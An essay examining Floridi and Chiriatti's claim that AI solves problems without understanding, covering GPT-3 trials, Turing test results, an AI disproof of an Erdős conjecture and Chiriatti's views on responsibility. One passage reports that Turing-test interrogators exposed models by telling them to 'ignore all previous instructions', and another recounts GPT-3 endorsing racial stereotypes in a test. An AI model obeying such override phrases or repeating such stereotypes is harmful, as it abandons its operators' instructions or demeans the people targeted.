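# Massimo Chiriatti's argument that AI acts without understanding, and how he says people should use it

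## What do Chiriatti and Floridi mean by AI that acts without understanding?

Massimo Chiriatti is an Italian technologist who holds that artificial intelligence solves problems without understanding them. He therefore concludes that people have to set the goals of AI systems, judge their output and answer for the decisions that follow. Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) argued for the first of these claims in *GPT-3*, a short commentary in the journal *Minds and Machines*, using OpenAI's text-generating system of the same name as their example. Chiriatti's co-author, Luciano Floridi, is a philosopher who was then at Oxford and is now at Yale.

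Chiriatti comes from industry. When the paper appeared, he led university programs at IBM Italia and was its chief technology officer for blockchain and digital currencies. According to his UNLEASH contributor profile, *Massimo Chiriatti*, he joined the computer maker Lenovo in October 2021 as chief technology and innovation officer for its Infrastructure Solutions Group in Italy. Chiriatti's curriculum vitae (2024) also lists teaching posts at Luiss and the Università Cattolica, a seat on a government commission on blockchain, and two books, *Humanless* (2019) and *Incoscienza artificiale* (2021), or "artificial unconsciousness". His employer has a large commercial interest in AI. Yicai Global's *China's Lenovo Turns a Loss in Fiscal Second Quarter* (2026) put Lenovo's AI-related revenue at $10.8 billion for the three months to September 30, 2026, or 36% of the total. Zhang Xiaohui's *Lenovo's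 Second-Quarter Revenue Passes $30 Billion for the First Time* (2026) reported that the Infrastructure Solutions Group's worldwide revenue rose 178% on the year before in the same quarter, and its sales of AI servers rose by more than 300%. That interest is a reason for caution about Chiriatti's advice to companies on adopting AI. It is a weaker reason to doubt the claim that AI understands nothing, because that claim does little to help sell AI and Floridi had published it before the two men wrote together.

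### What a language model is

GPT-3 is a language model, which means that its makers trained it on large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies (the prompt). It extends the prompt one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software then picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "The capital of France is", the piece "Paris" gets a high probability because many sentences in the training text continue that way, not because anyone entered the fact into the system.

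Training sets those probabilities. The software compares the model's prediction for a passage with the piece that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical values inside the network) to make that piece a little more probable. Floridi and Chiriatti give 110 million parameters for the first GPT in 2018, 1.5 billion for GPT-2 a year later and 175 billion for GPT-3, which cost an estimated $12 million to train.

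What interested them was how little this process requires. GPT-3 produced text that was a good statistical fit to the prompt, and its training had included nothing about which continuation was correct or true. They compared it with Google's search engine, which "reads" a query without understanding it and still returns relevant results. GPT-3 likewise kept going for whatever length the user specified, no matter whether the task was easy or hard, meaningful or meaningless. (Developers have since added further stages of training that reward answers people prefer or that a program can check, so the description fits the GPT-3 of 2020 better than it fits current systems.)

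### The mowed lawn

Chiriatti and Floridi start with an example in which either Alice, a person, or Ambrogio, a real robotic lawn mower, could have mowed a lawn. The two have different bodies, internal processes and ways of mowing, but nobody can tell with full certainty from the mowed lawn which of them did it.

Floridi and Chiriatti call this irreversibility, a term from computing and physics. A NOT gate, a circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, is reversible because anyone who knows the output knows the input. An exclusive-or gate has two inputs and outputs a 1 when exactly one of them is a 1, so someone who sees a 1 cannot tell whether the inputs were 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Mowing is like the exclusive-or gate because one cannot work back from the result to its source.

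They also bring in Leibniz's law, the principle that things with all their properties in common are one and the same thing:

∀x∀y(∀F(Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y)

Here F ranges over properties, so the formula means that for any x and y, if x and y have all the same properties, then x is y. The law needs to be applied with care here, because Ambrogio and Alice have hardly anything in common, even though their lawns share every property that an inspector could check. The likeness of the lawns is therefore no reason to treat Ambrogio and Alice as alike, and most of the paper's reasoning depends on this distinction between a product and its producer.

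Floridi and Chiriatti call a question irreversible when its answer does not show whether a human or a machine gave it, just as a mowed lawn does not show whether a person or a robot mowed it. These include mathematical questions (2 + 2 = ?), factual questions (what is the capital of France?) and yes-or-no questions (do you like ice cream?). They add that a wrong answer does not help identify the source either, presumably because people also get sums and capitals wrong.

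A reversible question is one whose answer may reveal who or what produced it. Floridi and Chiriatti give the examples "how many feet can you fit in a shoe?" and "what sorts of things can you do with a shoe?". They call these semantic questions, because answering them well requires understanding the meaning and context, and perhaps some experience of them. Anyone who has put on shoes knows that one foot goes into each, and that "feet" here means the part of the body, not the unit of length. On this view, a system that has only learned which words tend to follow which should struggle with such questions. Floridi and Chiriatti say these questions can expose a machine "at least until now", and they call that qualification essential.

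Chiriatti and Floridi don't define understanding in the paper. They seem to mean a grasp of meaning and context, which they contrast more than once with a "syntactic (statistical) capacity to associate words".

### What the Turing test can rule out

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

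Floridi and Chiriatti judged in 2020 that the prediction had failed. The Loebner Prize, a contest built on the test, still went to what they called the least unsuccessful program, and in their view the winners were not much better than refined versions of ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s. They rejected the 2014 announcement that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. One of them had been a judge, and they recall in a footnote that a BBC journalist asked "do you believe in God?" and "do you like ice-cream". A machine could get past such questions by tossing a coin. They blame the humans for asking irreversible questions. A Turing test is only as good as the interrogator's questions, which is why the question about the shoe matters.

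Floridi and Chiriatti argue that a machine could answer the semantic questions as well as any person and still not be intelligent, because passing the test is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. The test can therefore only rule out intelligence in machines that fail. In their lawn-mowing example, Ambrogio's result may be indistinguishable from Alice's, but this does not make Ambrogio like Alice in any respect.

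The lawn example supports the claim that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence. Floridi and Chiriatti give no argument that passing is necessary, and that claim is open to doubt. An intelligent being with no experience of human life might do badly at passing for human, as might an intelligent machine that gave itself away by being too fast and too accurate. This matters little to their conclusion, which depends only on the claim that passing is not sufficient.

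But if no answer, however good, can show that a machine is intelligent, then good enough answers cannot settle the question either way, and the paper has to base its case against the machine's intelligence on how the machine works. This is clearest where Floridi and Chiriatti discuss a passage Turing quoted from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". By 2020 a machine could write a sonnet. Floridi and Chiriatti suspect that Jefferson would have been unmoved, since his point was about how the sonnet came to be written, and they agree with him that this is what matters. For them, to describe GPT-3 as a system that finds statistically likely continuations is already to say that it does not understand. They do not consider at any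 length whether such a process could amount to some degree of understanding, or produce it, and a critic of their conclusion will challenge them on this.

### Decoupling

The lawn and the test lead Floridi and Chiriatti to the claim for which people mostly cite their paper. They write that the real point about AI is that we are increasingly separating the ability to solve a problem effectively from any need to be intelligent. Floridi calls this separation decoupling. The argument runs roughly as follows. A machine can reach the same result as a person, and the result does not show what kind of process led to it. We know that the machine's process involved no understanding, so the task did not require understanding, whatever people had assumed when only people could do it. The premise that the process involved no understanding is beyond dispute for Ambrogio, but for GPT-3 it depends on the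 account of the mechanism just described.

The claim sets no limit on what AI can do. Floridi and Chiriatti think that nobody writing about AI could ever have credibly called a book or paper "what computers cannot do". They see how far decoupling can go as an open question about human ingenuity, scientific discovery and the supply of good data, and explicitly say it has nothing to do with intelligence or consciousness. They expect some of the progress to come from people, who keep rearranging the world around what machines handle well. Floridi calls this enveloping. Semantic questions might therefore become irreversible one day. The position is hard to refute by pointing to a new achievement by a machine, but no achievement can support it either, so its truth has to rest on what one makes of the process.

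Floridi (2017) had already presented this idea before the collaboration, in *Digital's Cleaving Power and Its Consequences*, as one example of how digital technology can separate things that had always gone together and join things that had been separate. A person can sit in a coffee shop and be present on Facebook, which separates location from presence. Courts find that the internet extends beyond the borders within which their rulings apply, which separates law from territory. He argued that AI likewise separates problem solving from intelligence, and that people who think it puts intelligence into machines have it backwards.

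Floridi starts from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the founding document of the field. In it, John McCarthy and three colleagues defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. Floridi accepts this definition and stresses the "if". He considers it a fallacy to conclude that a machine's behavior is intelligent because we would call the same behavior intelligent in a person. A river takes the best available path to the lake and removes obstacles on its way, which we would think clever in a person, but no one thinks the river is clever. A dishwasher does not wash dishes as a person does, but the plates come out as clean or cleaner. A smartphone plays better chess than Floridi, and he says it never would have if engineers had waited for a spark of real artificial intelligence.

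These examples partly support Floridi's argument. The river shows that clever-looking behavior isn't always a sign of intelligence, but not that it never is. A river, a dishwasher and a chess program also each do one thing, whereas a language model will attempt almost any task that a user can put into words. Floridi would answer that this breadth only further decouples successful action from intelligence. Still, his argument is easier to make about these examples than about GPT-3.

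Floridi and Chiriatti describe what is happening as a divorce between "successful engineered agency and required biological intelligence". Agency in Floridi's use is the capacity to act on the world and reach a goal, and it need not involve a mind. An agent only has to respond to its surroundings, operate without constant outside direction and be able to adjust what it does. Floridi has since made this notion more central. The notice for one of his lectures, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, presents AI as a radically new kind of agency, made up of systems that solve problems and have serious consequences without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. So "acts without understanding" literally means that AI acts, with real effects, but does not understand.

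Chiriatti shares the decoupling claim as co-author, and the paper does not list who contributed which part. Credit for the idea belongs to Floridi, given the 2017 article. Chiriatti expresses a similar view in different terms in his solo writing. In *Artificial unconsciousness*, an essay for a translation company's research center, he calls AI systems "merely calculators of symbols", a theme he develops in his 2021 book.

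### The trials of GPT-3

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to researchers for testing in June 2020. The public knew it mainly through an essay in *The Guardian*, whose editors had compiled it by picking and rearranging passages from eight outputs. Floridi and Chiriatti thought the essay sensationalist and wanted to try the system themselves, starting with literature.

The prompt for the first trial was the opening sentence of *Sanditon*, the novel Jane Austen left unfinished when she died in 1817. A gentleman and a lady are travelling near the Sussex coast when their carriage overturns on a rough lane. In Austen's version the carriage is moving slowly, and the worst injury is the gentleman's sprained foot. GPT-3's continuation was very different, notably in the effects of the accident, but Chiriatti and Floridi still found it interesting. A reader who knew only that a carriage had overturned might well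 suppose that the passengers were injured, and they remark that a longer and more specific prompt gives a better result.

Next they gave GPT-3 the first four lines of "Tanto gentile e tanto onesta pare", Dante's sonnet about Beatrice, in the original Italian. They call the result intriguing. They found their Italian results in general impressive, given that most of the training text was probably English. They say GPT-3 writes better than many people, and they expected it to change writers' work and readers' habits.

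Chiriatti and Floridi base their verdict on tests of GPT-3. In the mathematics test, they asked it to solve x + 4 = 10, and it correctly answered 6. When they asked it to solve x + 40000 = 100000, it answered "50000" instead of 60000. A person who can solve the first equation can usually solve the second, because the method is the same. But GPT-3 works from patterns in text, and the text it was trained on presumably contained the first equation, or similar ones, far more often. For arithmetic, Chiriatti and Floridi recommend using a phone's calculator.

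Chiriatti and Floridi tested GPT-3 on semantics, which they treat as the Turing test proper, with the prompt "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?". GPT-3 began to produce irrelevant bits of language. They say this happened because it did not understand the meaning or context of the request.

To test GPT-3 on ethics, Chiriatti and Floridi asked it what it thought about black people. It made remarks that they describe as unacceptable and as a reflection of some of humanity's worst tendencies, and in a few further trials it regularly endorsed stereotypes. They had expected this because the system had learned from human writing. They did not test for gender bias but thought similar results were likely.

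Chiriatti and Floridi concluded that GPT-3 is an extraordinary piece of technology, but about as intelligent, conscious or perceptive as an old typewriter. They called the idea that it was the beginning of a general artificial intelligence "uninformed science fiction". They also said that OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for mathematics, semantics or ethics, so its failures in those areas were not defects.

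The trials are thin evidence. They consist of a handful of prompts to one model in 2020, and the paper prints only one exchange per test. Chiriatti and Floridi do not report how often they repeated a prompt, although a model that picks its words partly at random can answer differently the next time. They also did not put the same questions to people for comparison.

The tests also fit awkwardly with the theory that precedes them. Chiriatti and Floridi classify mathematical questions as irreversible even when the answer is wrong, so readers cannot tell from "50000" that a machine produced it. The answer shows only that GPT-3 was bad at sums. The ethical test did not separate the model from people either. Chiriatti and Floridi joke, sadly, that GPT-3 had passed a "racist Turing Test", since many humans would have made the same comments. The two results do lend some support to their account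 of the mechanism, because the model seems to have repeated patterns from its training text without checking whether the arithmetic was correct or the comments were decent.

That leaves the shoe question as the only test of the kind that, in Floridi and Chiriatti's theory, can tell a machine from a person. The words "at least until now" apply to exactly this case. Floridi and Chiriatti had allowed that a later system might answer such questions as a person would, as current models commonly do, and said they would then conclude that decoupling had gone further.

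## Does the argument hold now that AI passes the tests GPT-3 failed?

In their 2020 paper, Floridi and Chiriatti claim that success at a task does not prove intelligence, that GPT-3 had no understanding of what it wrote, and that seeing GPT-3 as the beginning of a general artificial intelligence was "uninformed science fiction". A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and later results affect each differently.

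### Passing the Turing test

The paper's low assessment of chatbots held up well for a few years. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported on a public online test in which GPT-3.5 passed for human in 20% of its games and the old chatbot ELIZA in 22%. GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of its games, and real people were judged human in 66% of theirs.

Jones and Bergen then ran the test in Turing's original form in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each interrogator had five minutes to question a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. The 284 participants, undergraduates in San Diego and paid volunteers from an online platform, played 1,023 games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played under two sets of instructions. Under the shorter set, the model had to convince the interrogator that it was human and was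 given some background on the game. The longer set added a persona, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. In a later round with 205 new participants, every game lasted fifteen minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the person.

| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
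| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not included |
| GPT-5 with persona | not included | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not included |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not included |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not included |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won more than half, so it did better than the people it played against. Turing predicted only a 30% win rate, which GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached even without the persona. His prediction, which Floridi and Chiriatti declared wrong in 2020, came true about 25 years late.

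The results of the games also contradicted their advice to catch a machine with semantic questions. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that such questions are easy for a model because its training text contains many descriptions of what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

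None of this proves that GPT-4.5 is intelligent, and some of the details favor Floridi and Chiriatti. ELIZA, which follows a short list of rules, fooled people in nearly a quarter of the shorter games, sometimes because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators mostly explained their judgments by citing style and the flow of the conversation. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning.

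The results count much more strongly against another part of their view, that failing the test shows a machine isn't intelligent. Among the undergraduates, GPT-4.5 won 28% of its games without the persona and 69% with it. The persona's paragraph about slang and shyness can hardly have made the model intelligent, so failing without it doesn't show that the model lacked intelligence. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

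### The unit distance problem

The paper's mathematical example became outdated even faster. GPT-3 could not solve x + 40000 = 100000. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 and specialists had worked on ever since.

The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős obtained

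n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* gives this as a gain of roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, which is small, but the conjecture had allowed for virtually none.

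Nine mathematicians checked the proof, and in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026) they explain why people had missed it. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The natural way to improve on the grid is to choose a richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Sawin shows that this only reproduces Erdős's result, so nothing suggested that the choice of number system mattered. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and used a sequence of ever richer systems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This version assumes only two older theorems.

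The mathematicians agree that the proof is correct and impressive, but they describe the model's achievement differently. Thomas Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and a vast stock of technical knowledge, which let it persist where people would have given up. That description would fit Floridi's view, since neither patience nor a large stock of techniques amounts to understanding. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and saw that it ran quickly through many ideas, then became methodical once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by luck, without "deep insight", though he did not claim that this had happened. He also wrote that he would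 have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he expected AI to solve many more problems soon that would be harder to explain away.

Floridi can explain successes of this kind with his idea of enveloping. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which summarizes his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to a dishwasher, which works because people have built a closed box around the task. Mathematics resembles such a box in some ways. OpenAI points out that mathematical problems are precise and that proposed proofs can be checked. This may help explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, but it does less to explain how a model found a connection nobody had set up for it to find, between geometry and a distant part of number theory.

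### The forecast

These results count heavily against the remark about science fiction. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built it to search for proofs. Two of the models that did so well at passing for human are direct successors of GPT-3. The view that Floridi and Chiriatti dismissed was only that GPT-3 might be a beginning. That view can hold even if, as one can fairly object, the later systems had added stages of training and are not just larger copies of GPT-3.

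The remark was wrong as a forecast if "general artificial intelligence" has its ordinary meaning, which concerns how wide a range of tasks a single system can perform and how well. It still holds if the term means a machine with a mind, like the ones in films, and Floridi and Chiriatti do mention Hollywood. But then it isn't a prediction about what machines will be able to do. Their theory couldn't have supported such a prediction anyway, because it sets no limit on decoupling.

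### Did GPT-3 understand anything?

The claim that GPT-3 had no understanding drew criticism long before these results. Blunt (2021), in *Imitating Imitation*, checked the paper's prompts and found that the question about the shoe ended with a stray quotation mark, as if a character in a story had just stopped speaking. GPT-3 continued the story, with a man telling a boy that ten feet fit in a shoe and the boy asking how many inches are in a yard. Blunt considered this reply relevant, because OpenAI had built GPT-3 to continue texts and "yard" has two meanings, just as "feet" does. The prompt about black people had the same stray mark, and GPT-3's continuation reads like a report of an interview with a racist man rather than the model's own opinion.

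Blunt had no access to GPT-3, so he tried the smaller GPT-2. When he put "Answer:" after the shoe question, GPT-2 replied "One" on the first attempt and attributed the answer to the journalist H. L. Mencken. In *Playing Games with AIs*, Adam Sobieszek and Tadeusz Price (2022) did something similar with GPT-3 and found that "one" became the most probable continuation once their prompt made clear that they wanted an answer. The only test in the 2020 paper that could have distinguished a machine from a person therefore depended on how its authors typed the question.

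GPT-3 had most likely learned part of a method for doing arithmetic. Blunt cites OpenAI's tests, in which it got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the subtraction problems and found only two alongside an answer, so GPT-3 cannot have been recalling the rest. Its accuracy dropped to 25% with four-digit numbers and 10% with five-digit numbers. A person who knows how to add doesn't usually get so much worse with longer numbers, but a system that only repeated sums it had seen would have failed much sooner. Blunt noted that a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, had scored only about 10% with three digits, and thought that models larger than GPT-3 might bring further sudden gains. Over the next five years, this view proved more accurate than the paper's forecast.

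Sobieszek and Price also proposed to replace the division between reversible and irreversible questions with a measure of how much an answer reveals. Suppose that an interrogator starts out thinking it equally likely that the other party is human (H) or not (¬H). After an answer A, the probability of a human is

P(H | A) = P(A | H) / (P(A | H) + P(A | ¬H))

To take invented figures, if 90% of people would answer "one" to the shoe question and a machine would do so 30% of the time, that answer raises the probability of a human from 50% to 75%. If the machine would also say "one" 90% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. A question of any kind is therefore useful only to the extent that people and machines answer it differently. Sums in which most of the digits are zeros can expose a machine that gets them wrong, because people rarely do. Obscure trivia can expose a machine that answers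 more of it correctly than a person would, and Sobieszek and Price expected this to become the better method. Jones and Bergen later found some support for this, as interrogators who picked a witness as the human because of something the witness did not know were among the most accurate.

Sobieszek and Price argued that GPT-3 had some grasp of meaning. Its vocabulary of 50,257 pieces of text can form more sequences of 18 pieces than there are atoms in the universe, so no model could store a probability for each. Training forces the model to find regularities from which it can calculate the probabilities, and these include relations between meanings as well as rules of grammar. For instance, GPT-3 could translate, probably because its training text contained some documents in several languages. If GPT-3 did learn relations between meanings, Floridi and Chiriatti were wrong to treat "statistical"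 as another word for "syntactic". Sobieszek and Price still saw a serious limit in GPT-3, because it was trained to produce plausible continuations, whether or not they were true. They also granted that anyone who defines meaning in terms of mental states can still deny that the model grasps meaning, but they thought we would learn little from this about what it can and can't do.

### What could count as evidence of understanding?

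Floridi and Chiriatti never say what answer to the shoe question would have shown understanding. Blunt points this out and shows that a correct answer would not be enough. He gave GPT-2 some silly questions that all had the answer "One", such as how many giraffes can perturb a lion, and it then said that one foot fits in a shoe. This supports their claim that success does not prove intelligence, a point that the philosopher John Searle had made in 1980 with his Chinese room. But it also creates a problem for their claim that GPT-3 lacks understanding. If no behavior could count as evidence of understanding, it is hard to see what would. No test result could then count against their claim, so the test results they offered could not support it either.

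The argument could still hold if, as they insist, what matters is how a machine arrives at its result. That claim would be testable if they also said which processes would amount to understanding. Researchers can look for signs of a method in a model's errors, as with the three-digit sums, or study the reasoning it writes down, but both kinds of evidence are incomplete. Gowers warns that much of the model's actual thought might happen behind each written step. He also expects any remaining advantage of human mathematicians over AI to be a matter of degree. If understanding also comes in degrees, it was bold to say that a system had none when it had learned part of how to subtract.

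The other way to defend the claim that AI lacks understanding is to define understanding as requiring experience or consciousness. No test result could then refute the claim, but it would also give no reason to distrust the machine's output, because a system could lack understanding in this sense and still never make a mistake. Chiriatti's practical advice depends on the lack of understanding affecting the output.

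Turing argued that if nobody can distinguish the machine from the person, nobody has grounds for calling only the person intelligent. This argument is incomplete because people have other grounds for attributing understanding to each other, including a shared biology and upbringing. Those grounds do not apply to a language model, but their absence does not show that the model understands nothing.

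### Floridi's reply

Floridi restated his position after ChatGPT appeared, in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023, *Philosophy & Technology*). The paper lists ways in which language models go wrong. They make up answers and references, get obvious facts wrong, miss trivial inferences and struggle with simple mathematics, including the numbers in crochet instructions. *Beyond symbol processing* (Gahrn-Andersen, 2025) recounts his main example, the question "What is the name of Laura's mother's only daughter?". The answer is Laura, and Floridi called ChatGPT's response "idiotic". He takes such failures to show that the models process text statistically without understanding its content. In a passage that van Lier quotes, he again concludes that AI decouples the ability to act from the need for intelligence, and now also from any need to "reflect, consider or grasp anything".

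Several of these examples no longer apply to current models. They have no trouble with Laura's name, and simple mathematics seems a poor example of their limits after the unit distance proof. They still sometimes invent references and get facts wrong, although less often than in 2023. Floridi anticipated this improvement when he compared such errors to zero-day exploits, security holes that can be used only until the software's maker learns of them, and noted that the models keep learning to avoid them.

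This leaves him with an awkward choice about what the examples are for. Let U stand for the model having some understanding. Before anyone runs a test,

P(U) = P(U | pass) · P(pass) + P(U | fail) · P(fail)

The probability of understanding before a test is thus an average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a failure would lower it, a pass has to raise it, even if only slightly. Floridi can't treat the wrong answer about Laura as evidence that ChatGPT understood nothing and then treat the right answer as no evidence. Floridi and Chiriatti made the same mistake when they wrote that excellent output "means nothing" as to the true intelligence of its source. Such output doesn't prove intelligence, but it can be evidence of it. Floridi could reply that the failures only illustrate a conclusion he had drawn from the way the models work,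 but his critics dispute that inference.

Chiriatti has not changed his mind. In a conversation in Public Seminar (2025), he still distinguished solving a puzzle from understanding it. According to Moritz College of Law, he has also suggested that people should spend less time debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are and what their growing presence requires of us.

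## Why does Chiriatti say AI is not a mind, and who answers for what it does?

Chiriatti calls AI "artificial unconsciousness", a phrase he used as the title of his 2021 book and of the English essay in which he calls AI systems calculators of symbols. The book, *Incoscienza artificiale*, has a preface by Floridi and an afterword by Vincenzo Paglia, a Catholic archbishop. According to the bookseller's description, Chiriatti thinks machines merely carry out human instructions and have little to do with emotions, courage, responsibility or imagination. FBK Magazine's *Slow, Fast, and Lightning-Fast Thinking* (2025) explains that the phrase stresses AI's inability to grasp cause and effect, or the significance of the data it processes. In Italian, *incoscienza* can also mean recklessness, or acting without thought for the consequences, which suits his argument.

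In the essay, Chiriatti imagines that people transfer the abilities nature and culture gave them to a more powerful technical platform. He writes that the result would be a great achievement but would lack human ethics and intelligence. He also says that consciousness is "incomputable", but he gives no argument of his own and turns to the American philosopher John Searle to explain why AI lacks it.

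### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in strings of characters, which are questions, though he has no way of knowing that. He uses the rule book to choose which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, and the people outside conclude that whoever is in the room knows Chinese. Searle still doesn't understand a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

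In the 1990 article that Chiriatti cites, Searle turned the story into a short argument:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they operate on symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about something.
3. Operating on symbols formally is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

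Critics mostly attack the third premise, which the story of the room is meant to support. Many reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and characters might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that even if he memorized the rule book and worked outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, he would still understand no Chinese. His critics respond that he would then be running a second system in his head, and that his ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether that system understands it.

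The story also depends on our being able to picture the work. To produce one piece of text, GPT-3 does roughly one multiplication for each of its 175 billion parameters. A person in the room doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years for each piece. Searle would say that speed makes no difference in principle, and he may be right, but our intuitions about whether such a process could amount to understanding are not very reliable at that scale.

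Chiriatti takes more from Searle's Chinese room argument than it contains. He says Searle held that AI cannot be intelligent if it is not conscious, but Searle's conclusion is only about what a program can do by itself. Searle thought some machines could think, since he regarded the brain as one. The argument also gives no reason to distrust an AI system's output, because Searle assumes the room's answers are perfect.

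### Meaning as shared experience

Chiriatti's other reason does affect the output. He describes meaning as a "vast body of shared experience" that people rarely write down because they can take it for granted. Machines have access only to what people externalize. He quotes the linguist Tullio De Mauro, who says words touch things lightly and only at certain points, which societies establish creatively. Common sense is also part of this unwritten knowledge, and Chiriatti illustrates the lack of it with a self-driving car that mistakes a roadside snowman for a person.

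If this is right, AI should make more mistakes about things people have recorded little about. In an interview with the Italian magazine DiverCity, published by Bandieri (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, Chiriatti said that some people's experiences, bodies and contexts hardly appear in the data, and that a system then tends to overlook or oversimplify them. This is a good practical reason for caution, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. But people have written down far more of their experience than he suggests, which is probably why questions about it did so little to expose the machines in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

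The two reasons are also hard to reconcile. Chiriatti calls shared experience "a set of data that machines cannot access". If only data is missing, cameras, sensors and more text could supply some of it, and machines would understand more. But if Searle is right, no amount of data would make them understand. Chiriatti quotes the philosopher Guido Vetere, who holds that greater computing power will not bring greater comprehension until someone shows that comprehension is itself a calculation. That fairly states what the two sides disagree about, but it doesn't show which is right.

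### Misleading words

Chiriatti blames part of the confusion on language. He writes that we lack a neutral vocabulary for what machines do, so we borrow words from human life and then take them literally. This habit of describing or treating a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions is called anthropomorphism.

His main example is "learning". He says that when people learn, the brain's neural map changes permanently, and that learning a language also gives symbols a meaning. Training also makes lasting changes to a language model's parameters, so the first half of this definition fits the machine quite well. The word "learning" is therefore misleading only if the machine grasps no meaning, which is what Chiriatti set out to show.

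He makes a similar point about "decisions". He says AI suggests decisions but does not make real ones, because it has no awareness of itself or of the context. He does not keep to this distinction elsewhere in the essay, where he writes of a system "that makes decisions for the community" and of a machine that has "already decided" which options to show us. He also writes that a machine talking to someone online "will understand whether it has convinced you" and will change its tone until it gets its result. These lapses support his complaint that neutral words are hard to find. They also suggest that the borrowed words are useful, or he would have managed without them.

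His use of "intelligence" causes a more serious problem. He defines it as "the ability to accomplish complex objectives". By that definition, the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was intelligent, whatever went on inside it. But decoupling is supposed to mean that a system can succeed at a task without intelligence, and this definition makes success at complex tasks the same thing as intelligence. Chiriatti could repair the argument by saying that AI separates intelligence from understanding, but he would then have to drop his claim, made in the same essay, that AI systems are not truly intelligent.

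Chiriatti's description of AI systems as "calculators of symbols" also seems to conflict with a passage in which he says that AI is an object "becoming a subject". Most of that passage can be read in a way that removes the conflict. He divides technology into simple tools such as hammers, automatic machines that follow rules we have entered, and autonomous systems that work with rules drawn from data. He says AI gains autonomy because people delegate more and more agency to it. An AI system could therefore take the role of a subject in our dealings with it, by answering us and acting for us, while remaining a calculator inside. But that reading does not account for his remark that the gap closes when an object "experiences the world autonomously", because a calculator of symbols with no consciousness does not experience anything.

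### Who answers for a decision

Bandieri asked Chiriatti where human responsibility ends when an AI system makes a decision. He replied that nobody can delegate responsibility to a system, because AI is not a moral agent. It is an artifact that people design and use inside organizations. Because those organizations make choices, they should spell out who defines the objectives, who selects the data and who determines when an output is acceptable. He sees a risk that people will treat automation as inevitable and use it to avoid making a judgment.

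A moral agent is, roughly, someone who can weigh reasons for and against an act and whom others can fairly blame for it. Current AI systems plausibly do not qualify. Even if they don't, a system can cause harm without any person being to blame, because the designers may have taken every reasonable precaution and the user may have had no way to foresee the result. Chiriatti's demand that organizations assign responsibility in advance is the right response to such cases. But it is a proposal about how to organize work, and he can't derive it from the nature of machines.

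A reader can reject everything Chiriatti says about consciousness and still accept what he says about responsibility. An employer can be liable for what employees do at work, even though employees have minds. If someone proved that AI systems understand what they write, a bank that used one to refuse loans would still owe its customers an explanation.

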